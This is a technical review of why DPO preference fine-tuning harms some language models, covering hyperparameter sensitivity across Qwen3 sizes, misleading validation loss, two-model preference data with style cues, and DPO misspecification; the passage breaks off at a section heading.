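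The training set had 611 questions. For each question, the chosen response was the correct concept, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other concepts in the dataset. "Dynamic" DPO picks the rejected concept during training rather than beforehand. Each trained model then had to find other questions about the same concept. The table gives each model's mean average precision over the first ten results, which is higher when matching questions appear nearer the top. "Familiar" questions come from the same collection as the training data, and "new" ones come from other surveys.

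| Training | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, new | DeepSeek, familiar | DeepSeek, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 71.7 |
| SFT | 74.2 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 72.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 69.9 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 72.7 |
| Dynamic DPO | 73.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

Dynamic DPO scored 3.6 points higher than ordinary DPO for Qwen on familiar questions, but slightly lower for DeepSeek. The paper reports an average drop of 0.3 points for DeepSeek, but averaging all twelve published precision and recall scores gives a drop of about 0.17, and some of the scores rose.

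The paper suggests that DeepSeek's reasoning habits became "locked" during its earlier training and that changing the rejected answers disrupted them. No experiment tests this, and a drop of a few tenths of a point hardly needs an explanation. Each result comes from a single run, although preliminary tests suggested that results varied little between runs.

The two models differed more after ordinary DPO, which lowered Qwen's score on familiar questions by 3.1 points and raised DeepSeek's by 1.3. Qwen, the chat model, was therefore the more fragile of the two. It returned no concept for 52 of the 405 familiar questions before training and for only one afterward, so failures to answer don't explain the drop. But the search also uses the trained model's hidden states to compare questions, and DPO could have made those comparisons worse.

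The paper is also unclear about how much the two versions of DPO differed. One passage describes ordinary DPO as drawing new rejected concepts at the start of every epoch. If so, both methods would give each question a fresh random concept on every pass, and much of Qwen's 3.6-point difference could be chance. Elsewhere the paper calls the ordinary rejected answers static, which would mean there was a real difference between the methods.

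Even a solid result would not isolate the effect of reasoning training. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, so the two models already differed before their final fine-tuning.

### Long pretraining as an explanation

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose a more general cause of fragility, which is that very long pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to any later change. Their main example is OLMo-1B, a small open model. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

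To test sensitivity without fine-tuning, they added random noise to the weights of models at different stages of pretraining. Noise of the same size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Random noise contains no information from fine-tuning data, so this test separates a model's fragility from the effects of what that data contains.

Extra pretraining could backfire if it makes a model more vulnerable to damage from fine-tuning. Suppose it raises a model's score by 1 point, but the same fine-tuning then lowers the score by 5 points instead of 2. The longer-trained model starts 1 point ahead and finishes 2 points behind. A lower learning rate would make the fine-tuning update smaller, which would do less damage and might preserve the lead, so the learning rate matters a great deal to the hypothesis.

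The OLMo-1B comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of pretraining tokens. The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so later checkpoints usually differ in learning rate too. The comparison also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether DPO has the same effect.

The hypothesis fits the contrast between Llama and Gemma. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Google pretrained Gemma-2-9B on about 8 trillion. Llama's sudden loss of maths ability at the highest learning rate would also be expected if its weights were sensitive. But the two models also differ in architecture, pretraining data and chat training, so comparing just these two can't show that the number of tokens was responsible.

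Pretraining length doesn't explain the order in which the 17 models in *ECHO* collapsed. LLaMA-1-7B, pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, collapsed at the shortest budget, and Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained on up to 18 trillion, collapsed at the next shortest. However, these models collapsed under an extreme loss, and a model that resists such a collapse could still forget maths easily.

The refusal experiments by Lu and colleagues are the closest thing to a test under DPO, and they suggest the opposite. After the same SFT and DPO, OLMo-2-1B refused far more unsafe prompts when it had been pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens than on 49 billion.

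Lu and colleagues weren't testing the overtraining hypothesis, and refusing harmful requests is a different ability from solving maths problems. A direct test would apply the same SFT and DPO to several checkpoints from one pretraining run, at more than one learning rate, and measure maths before and after each stage. Nobody seems to have published such a test. A check that takes less compute would be to add equal amounts of random noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, scaled to the size of their weights, and see whether Llama's maths fails first.

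## Five sizes of Qwen3 and the choice of settings

Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept nearly all its maths skill at one SimPO learning rate and lost more than a quarter of it at double that rate, so whether the model seems fragile depends on which rate a developer tries. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, measured how much such choices matter by running DPO many times on each of five models from one family.

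### A grid of learning rates and betas

Mahadik and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained each one with the same SFT on about 1.9 million examples, then with one pass of DPO over about 259,000 preference pairs (2,031 steps). Both datasets come from Dolci, the open training data for Olmo 3. At every size, they tried all nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus a few extra settings that differed by size. They then tested every trained model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat tests, in which another model judges the answers. The other seven, which the paper calls static, have fixed scoring rules and include GSM8K and several tests of knowledge and common sense.

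One of the chat tests gives each model an Elo rating, a score based on how often its answers beat those of other models. At 4B, the best and worst settings produced models about 295 points apart, even though both runs used the same SFT checkpoint, data and loss function. At that gap, the better model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worse one. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points. If that is the gain from the best setting, the worst setting left the model about 119 points below the checkpoint, which it would beat in only about one comparison in three.

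The table shows the learning rate of the best setting at each size, in units of 10⁻⁶.

| Size | Chat tests | Static tests | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4B | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8B | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 |

For chat, the best learning rate at 14B was a twentieth of the best at 0.6B. Seven of the fifteen best values lie at the edge of the range tried for that size, so the true best may lie outside it. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for the static tests was ten times the best for chat. The opposite happened to Llama-3-8B-Instruct under SimPO, where a higher rate improved chat and hurt maths. But the settings often rank differently across the seven tests in the static average, so that average is weak evidence about maths alone.

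Some tasks are much less sensitive to these settings. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned DPO for paraphrase detection and found only modest differences between learning rates and between betas. The model had already had nine epochs of SFT on the task, and its answers were only labels, so there was little free text for a bad setting to degrade.

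### Reusing settings at another size

To measure what happens when a developer reuses settings, Mahadik and colleagues put all benchmarks on a common scale. For each benchmark they subtracted the average score across settings and divided by the standard deviation, then averaged the results into a single score, Z. The normalized regret of a chosen setting is

$$\text{Regret}=\frac{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{chosen}}}{Z_{\text{best}}-Z_{\text{worst}}}$$

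Regret is 0 for the best setting in the comparison and 1 for the worst. The same formula works for a single benchmark. With the Elo ratings at 4B, a setting that equalled the SFT checkpoint would have a regret of 176/295, or about 0.60. Regret gives a setting's position between the best and the worst, not the size of the loss, so even if all nine settings gave nearly identical models, the worst would still have a regret of 1.

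The 0.6B and 1.7B models both got their best overall score among the nine shared settings with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.01. That setting was practically the worst for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret for the 8B model was only 0.287. The best setting for the 8B model, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the same beta, also worked well for the 4B model, with a regret of 0.028. Researchers who used only the higher learning rate would have tested the 1.7B model at its best and the 4B model near its worst, and might have concluded that the 4B model was fragile.

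Rank correlations show a similar pattern for chat quality. A correlation of 1 means that the nine settings rank in the same order for two models, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.70 between the two smallest models and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three largest. It was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, for all six pairs that matched one of the two smallest models with one of the three largest.

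The exact numbers are uncertain. With nine settings, a correlation needs a magnitude of around 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and most of the negative correlations are weaker than that. The chat scores at 0.6B also depend on the judge. When Mahadik and colleagues repeated the judging with a second model, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.27 at 0.6B, compared with 0.90 or more at every other size. The judges therefore agreed closely at 1.7B, where the ranking of settings also differed from the rankings at all three larger sizes.

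Each setting had one training run, so the differences between settings include random variation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a comparison of training methods at several model sizes, DPO's accuracy at 3B averaged 14.4% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across random seeds, compared with only 0.6 points at 1.5B. Variation of that size could easily swap the order of two neighbouring settings, but it is unlikely to produce a gap of 295 Elo points.

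The same study found that the best method can also change with model size. At 3B, SimPO scored 6.9%, below the model's baseline and worse than SFT, DPO and KTO (another preference method). At 7B it scored highest, with 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. SFT scored only about 18% at 3B, so most of SimPO's improvement has little to do with preference training. Still, testing only at 3B would have led a developer to reject the method that worked best at 7B.

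There is less evidence about other model families. Mahadik and colleagues ran the nine shared settings on three Llama models and compared each with the Qwen3 model nearest in size. The rankings of the settings agreed for the smallest pair (0.67) but not for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B (−0.67) or for the two 8B models (−0.40). Llama-3.1-8B scored best overall at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, four times the best rate for Qwen3-8B, so the Llama 3 family doesn't always need an unusually low learning rate.

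Tuning can't remove every difference between models, because one may tolerate a much wider range of settings than another. That range would be a better measure of fragility than the result at any single setting. The scores that Mahadik and colleagues released could give a rough estimate of it. Two of their chat tests report win rates against the SFT checkpoint, so one could count how many of the nine shared settings have win rates below 50% at each size.

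### Reusing settings on other preference data

Mahadik and colleagues also repeated the nine shared settings with UltraFeedback instead of the Dolci pairs, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table shows the best overall setting for each dataset (learning rate in units of 10⁻⁶, then beta) and the regret from using that setting on the other dataset.

| Size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci's best on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback's best on Dolci |
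|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. Regret depended on beta as well as the learning rate. For the 8B model on Dolci, at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.04 increased regret from 0.287 to 1.00.

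The content of the data may not fully explain why the best settings differed between the datasets. UltraFeedback has only 60,000 training pairs, so one pass took about 469 steps, less than a quarter as many as on Dolci. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is nearly the same on both datasets, about 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. The larger models may therefore have needed a similar total amount of training, with a higher rate making up for the shorter run. This wouldn't explain the change in beta, and the best UltraFeedback settings all used the highest learning rate tested, so the best rate could be even higher. A learning rate copied from a published recipe may be wrong for a dataset of a different size.

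### Why the lowest validation loss is a poor guide

When Mahadik and colleagues chose settings by DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs, the setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.53 on all eleven benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat tests. Picking a setting at random would give about 0.50 if scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst.

Validation loss looked better as a way to choose settings in an earlier search by the same group. That search allowed much higher learning rates and used an algorithm to look for settings with a low loss. The lowest-loss runs had an average regret of 0.16 on the static tests and 0.39 on the chat tests. At 1.7B, the lowest-loss run ranked 16th of 18 for chat. These runs started from different SFT checkpoints, so their regrets aren't directly comparable with those from the main grid.

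Part of the problem is that the loss depends on beta multiplied by the margin. A margin of 100 nats with a beta of 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 nats with a beta of 0.02, though the first model has changed its relative preference twice as much. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* demonstrates this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a finished chat model, trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are averages over four seeds, and the second run used half the learning rate of the first.

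| Measurement after training | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL divergence from the reference model (nats per token) | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

The two models have almost identical losses, but one moved about three times as far from its reference and scored 14 points lower. A developer who looked only at the loss would have no reason to choose one over the other.

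Comparing runs with the same beta avoids this problem but doesn't make the loss reliable. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates within each beta, the correlation between a lower loss and a better overall score ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. Reward accuracy on the training pairs correlated strongly with the overall score for the two smallest models (0.95 and 1.00) but not for the others (−0.40 to 0.11).

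### The two roles of beta

With plain gradient descent, a smaller beta shrinks each update as a lower learning rate would, but it also raises the margin that the loss demands. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* models the result by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some small value τ. The margin m at that point satisfies

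$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)=\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the gradient is β/2. If β is below 2τ, this gradient is too small to change the model much. As β rises above 2τ, the final margin grows until β is about 4.6τ, then shrinks because a smaller margin is enough to satisfy the loss.

A sweep with the same Qwen3 chat model on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, has this shape. The learning rate was the same throughout.

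| Beta | Average margin (nats) | KL divergence from the reference model (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 0.07 |

The formula matches the shape of the curve but overestimates its peak. With τ estimated from this sweep (about 0.0006), it predicts a peak margin of around 465 nats, three times the observed average. The formula describes a single pair, while the measurements average over many pairs that affect one another.

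A model can therefore look robust at a very low beta only because training barely changed it. This matters most with plain gradient descent, which the sweep used. Adam almost entirely cancels beta's effect on step size for betas between 0.01 and 0.2. Mahadik and colleagues used a version of Adam and stayed within that range, so the differences they found between betas probably come from the size of the margin the loss requires.

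### Choosing settings from partial runs

Short trials on the model itself were a better guide to its settings than the best settings from a neighbouring size. After 600 of the 2,031 steps, the ranking of settings on all eleven benchmarks resembled the final ranking, with correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, choosing the leading setting at step 600 gave zero regret, while copying the best setting from 1.7B gave almost the maximum regret.

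No single stopping point is safe for every model. With UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at about 30% of training correlated with the final rankings at 0.65 to 0.85. But for the 1.7B model, the correlation was only 0.08 at about 20% of training before it recovered to 0.72. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using partial runs only to narrow the choice of settings.

Partial runs may also miss damage that appears late. Li and colleagues trained 17 models, and several collapsed only in the longer runs. An early ranking can identify promising settings, but it can't rule out a later collapse.

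Search algorithms that use earlier results to propose new settings can help too, though Mahadik and colleagues tested them only in simulations built from their completed runs. The most consistent algorithm found better settings than random search when there was enough computing time for about 16 full runs, but no algorithm had a detectable advantage when there was enough for only two.

### Chosen reward in a tool-calling model

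Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found a simpler warning sign in Qwen3.5-9B. The model was tested on 375 customer-service tasks, in which it talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools, for example to change a flight booking. Tang paired successful and failed attempts by the model at the same task and found the turn where they diverged. The successful attempt's next action became the chosen response, and the failed attempt's became the rejected one. This produced 161 preference pairs.

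Tang tried 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of steps, and describes three in detail. The chosen reward is the chosen response's DPO score, so a negative value means the correct action is less likely than under the reference model.

| Beta | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Reward accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Average task score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
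| 0.20 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

The worst run had the largest margin, and reward accuracy hardly differed between runs. Only the chosen reward matched how the runs performed. The first two runs had the same beta and learning rate, so 50 extra steps were enough to turn a small improvement into damage. With so few pairs, even 100 steps meant going through the data about five times.

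A positive chosen reward may be a useful sign here because a tool call, like a maths answer, has few acceptable alternatives. This sign isn't reliable everywhere, though. The best maths data for the two Baichuan models made the chosen answers slightly less likely, and Gemma-2-9B collapsed even though its chosen responses had become more likely.

The benefit of the successful run is also uncertain. Tang selected it partly for its score on the same tasks the training pairs came from, and reports no error bars. Its gain of 0.017 could partly reflect picking the best of 16 runs.

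An earlier version of the experiment failed because the model trained without the planning instructions it received in use, not because of beta or the learning rate. Its average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. Tang fixed this mismatch by adding the instructions to the training prompts, but also changed how the pairs were filtered, so the instructions may not account for the whole improvement.

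## Preference data written by only two models

Developers reuse methods for building preference pairs, just as they reuse learning rates. One of the cheapest methods needs only two models. For each prompt, a stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker model from the same family writes the rejected one. No judge compares the two, because the developer assumes the stronger model's response is better. This method, which Olmo 3's developers also used, has greatly improved some starting checkpoints and made others worse.

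### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* named the idea after the "delta", or difference in quality, between the two answers. According to the hypothesis, a model can learn from that difference and surpass both writers, even if both are weaker than the model being trained.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge, raised it to 63.0. The 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, so the 0.4-point lead means little, but the six-point gain is far too large to be luck. OLMo-2-7B-SFT improved from 50.0 to 55.0 with answers from the same two Qwen models.

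When a 72B Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 32B or 14B one wrote the rejected answers, Tülu-3-8B-SFT got worse, and both answers became less likely. The paper suggests that training had made the model less likely to give answers much better than its own. With the successful 3B and 1.5B pair, the model's average on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) still fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the official data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so Tülu may have learned that difference along with the useful ones.

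Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing the Delta* that preference data written by two models also works for a reasoning model, Nemotron-8B. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model helped it about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. Using better models to write the chosen responses brought little further gain in maths but steady gains in science and code.

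### Six chat models on the same prompts

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) tested the method on six finished chat models. The prompts came from a preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which many models had written the answers and a judge model had ranked them. In the new version, Qwen3-4B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Each run took 1,000 steps with a length-normalized DPO loss and a beta of 5 or 10. That gives a demand of at most 1 nat per token, far below the level that made models collapse onto one token.

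The table shows each model's average score on seven benchmarks and how many points it gained or lost.

| Model | Before | Many writers and a judge | Two writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 45.42 | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 35.98 | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 43.93 | +0.52 | −0.71 |
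| Aya-23-8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Much of the decline was in coding. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat lost 9.3 points on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and 6.1 on HumanEval, another coding test. Mistral lost 5.5 points on MBPP and would have gained slightly overall if that test were excluded. Aya improved overall but still lost 4.7 points on MBPP.

The choice of settings may have contributed. Curci and colleagues selected each model's beta and learning rate by its scores on maths, science and instruction following, which do not measure damage to coding. For the six-model comparison, they tried only learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, while the Tülu experiments had searched from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. They later found that 10⁻⁶ often did serious damage with the new answers and that 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate, was often best. They searched lower rates in later experiments but did not update the comparison.

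### When a style habit predicts the label

Two writers differ in their habits as well as their quality. If the chosen writer uses bullet points more often, a model can lower its loss by favouring bullet points, whatever the answers say. Curci and colleagues worked out how well one such habit predicts which answer is the chosen one:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\left|p_c-p_r\right|$$

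Here p_c and p_r are the shares of the chosen and rejected writers' answers that show the habit. Suppose the habit is using bullet points and the shares are 0.9 and 0.3. In 63% of pairs, only the chosen answer has bullet points. In another 34%, both or neither have them, and a guess is right half the time. The accuracy is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. Collecting more pairs from the same two writers doesn't change this. Reversing the habit in another subject doesn't help either. If the shares were 0.9 and 0.3 in maths but 0.3 and 0.9 in coding, bullet points would predict nothing overall, but they would still be 80% accurate within each subject.

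A controlled experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how far DPO can exaggerate a stylistic habit. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold sections per answer when asked to include some. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three sections and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three sections, the average hardly changed.

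A result by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain such overshooting. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions π_c and π_r, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula depends on how much more common an answer is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whether the difference comes from style or quality. If answers differed only in whether they had bullet points, the shares of 0.9 and 0.3 would multiply the odds of bullet points by (0.9/0.3) ÷ (0.1/0.7) = 21 at a beta of 1. A model that started with bullet points in half its answers would end up with them in 95%, more often than either writer. At a beta of 0.1 the factor is 21¹⁰, so nearly every answer would have them.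 Real training stops well before this minimum, but it moves in the same direction.

The two-writer data contained obvious cues to which model wrote each answer. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. Dividing by length in the loss reduces this bias but may not remove it. Curci and colleagues also gave a simple classifier 11 style features of answers to maths problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. For two OLMo 2 writers whose answers hardly differed in length, it ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. This rose to 100% for another pair of writers, picked as an extreme case.

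During training, reward accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on two-writer data than on the original data, although the resulting models were worse. The models may have learned to tell the two writers apart by style, but a larger gap in real quality would also make the pairs easier to distinguish. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style cues and retrain, because the cues vary too much between subjects to list and control. So the link between style and the lost points is plausible but unproven.

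*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from safety training. It applied DPO to six SFT models using 10,000 safety prompts. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model in training wrote the rejected ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, yet jailbreaks still often succeeded. The safest models came from pairs in which the model wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them, so DPO could not lower the loss by learning differences between writers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused less often after training on its own answers, but in most of its pairs, both answers were refusals.

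### Other pairs and more writers

The prompts were designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, so they might have been a poor fit for the six chat models. To check this, Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT itself. The original data raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points, while data from five pairs of writers changed it by −0.14 on average. A mismatch between prompts and model therefore can't be the main problem. The table gives the change for each pair of writers, and for a dataset with nine writers and no judge.

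| Trained model | Qwen3 4B, 0.6B | Qwen3 32B, 0.6B | OLMo 2 32B, 1B | OLMo 2 7B, 1B | Gemma 2 27B, 9B | Nine writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +0.46 | +0.67 | −0.44 | −0.88 | −0.53 | Not run |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.15 | +0.17 | +1.32 | +0.78 | +0.33 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | +1.64 | +0.32 | +0.98 | +0.57 | +0.57 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | −1.02 | +0.18 | +0.98 | +0.25 | +0.36 | +0.54 |
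| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | −0.71 | −0.14 | +0.53 | +0.22 | +0.80 | +0.06 |

Whether a model got worse also depended on which models wrote the data. OLMo2-1B-SFT lost points when OLMo or Gemma models wrote it and gained when Qwen models did, while Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and Mistral lost points only with Qwen-written data. Mistral did slightly better with data from the Gemma pair than with the original data (+0.80 against +0.52), so data from two models is not always worse than data from many.

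For the nine-writer dataset, Curci and colleagues sorted the writers into three tiers by benchmark scores and always took the chosen answer from the higher tier. Compared with the average single-pair dataset, this improved three of the four models and made no difference for Mistral. The gains varied by skill. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat improved by 9.1 points on instruction following but lost 3.1 on GSM8K and 2.7 on MBPP.

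All four models still gained much less than from the original data. One reason may be that the higher tier always wins, so a model that could recognize the writers could still predict every label. Recognizing them may not be hard. In *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preferences between descriptions of emotions, a simple text classifier was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven systems wrote a description. Predicting the preferred description from the writers alone scored 65.5, against 66.5 for a fine-tuned judge. Another possible remedy is to add pairs in which neither answer wins. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) picks these pairs by how much they affect a model's reliance on misleading features.

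### The quality of the chosen answers

Two-writer data might also fail because the chosen answers aren't good enough. Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers separately, using Tülu-3-8B-SFT and five answers of different quality to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the best answer was always chosen, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever of the other four was rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved. GSM8K scores hardly varied, so the effect is mainly on chat quality.

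In another test, they kept the chosen answers the same and replaced the rejected ones to widen the quality gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Improving the chosen answers, with a similar gap, added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers effectively caps the trained model's performance, but the Tülu result with two small models contradicts a strict version of this. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has a win rate of only 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, yet Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 36.1% by learning to prefer its answers to the other model's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that using a better model to write the chosen answers brought little further benefit once that model matched the one being trained.

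The quality of the chosen responses doesn't explain the six-model results well either. Replacing Qwen3-4B with the much larger Qwen3-32B removed the loss for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat but cut Gemma's gain from 1.64 to 0.32 points.

### When one comparison is too common

DPO can also go wrong when every label is correct and style plays no part. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to

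$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so this model can't raise both relative to C. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ because A is better than C. That also makes B, the best answer, less likely, even though those comparisons don't include B. If nearly all comparisons are between A and B, DPO lowers θ, which makes B more likely. The table shows where training ends when beta is 1 and the data contains only one type of comparison.

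| Comparison in the data | A | B (best) | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| A over C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| B over A | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |

When the data includes all three comparisons, training still lowers the average reward if A and C are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs. Unlimited data and perfect optimization don't prevent this. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward, because it would account for the rewards of all three answers.

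A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it is far less constrained, but it still can't set the probability of every possible answer independently. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to each answer's score during training so the model doesn't have to fit the preferences by itself. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.3% with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, up from 25.4% before training. AuxDPO is promising, but the test didn't vary how often each comparison occurred, so it doesn't show that those frequencies had limited DPO's score.

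Data written by only two models are an extreme case, because one model's answers are always preferred to the other's and there are no answers from a third source. Training on the same comparisons could improve one model and harm another, depending on how each model's weights connect those answers to everything else it might write. Nobody has tested this explanation on the six chat models.

### Why only some models lost ground

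All six models trained on the same pairs, so the style cues alone can't explain why they fared differently. Part of the difference comes from how much each model could learn from the prompts. The original data raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's score by 3.2 points, so although it scored 3.0 points lower with the two-writer data, it still finished just above its starting score. Mistral scored only 1.2 points lower with the two-writer data than with the original data, but it finished below its starting score because even the original data had barely helped it.

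It is harder to explain why the difference between the datasets ranged from 1.0 points for Aya to 4.1 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The difference was larger for all three Qwen models than for the other three. This may not be because Qwen writers are especially bad for Qwen models, since Gemma had the largest difference of the four models tested when Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers.

The quality of the rejected answers relative to the model's own also doesn't fully explain which models degrade. The rejected answers in the OLMo pairs came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which scores 67.5 on GSM8K. OLMo2-1B-SFT scores 51.9, so training on these pairs may have hurt it by making better answers than its own less likely. But Mistral scores only 45.0, and it improved when trained on the same pairs.

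A direct test would be to count each model's bullet points, boxed results and other habits before and after training, and check whether the models that changed most in style also declined most at coding. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat would be the obvious place to start because it declined the most, but Curci and colleagues trained it with only one pair of writers and left it out of the nine-writer test.

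## How Llama 3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 keep training stable

Olmo 3's developers combined two-model data with other pairs and limited the amount of training, and DPO improved their models on most tests. DPO also succeeded on Llama 3 and on Tülu 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters. All three families began preference training from an SFT checkpoint. Their developers also added safeguards, but published controlled comparisons for only some of those safeguards.

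### Llama 3's changes to the loss

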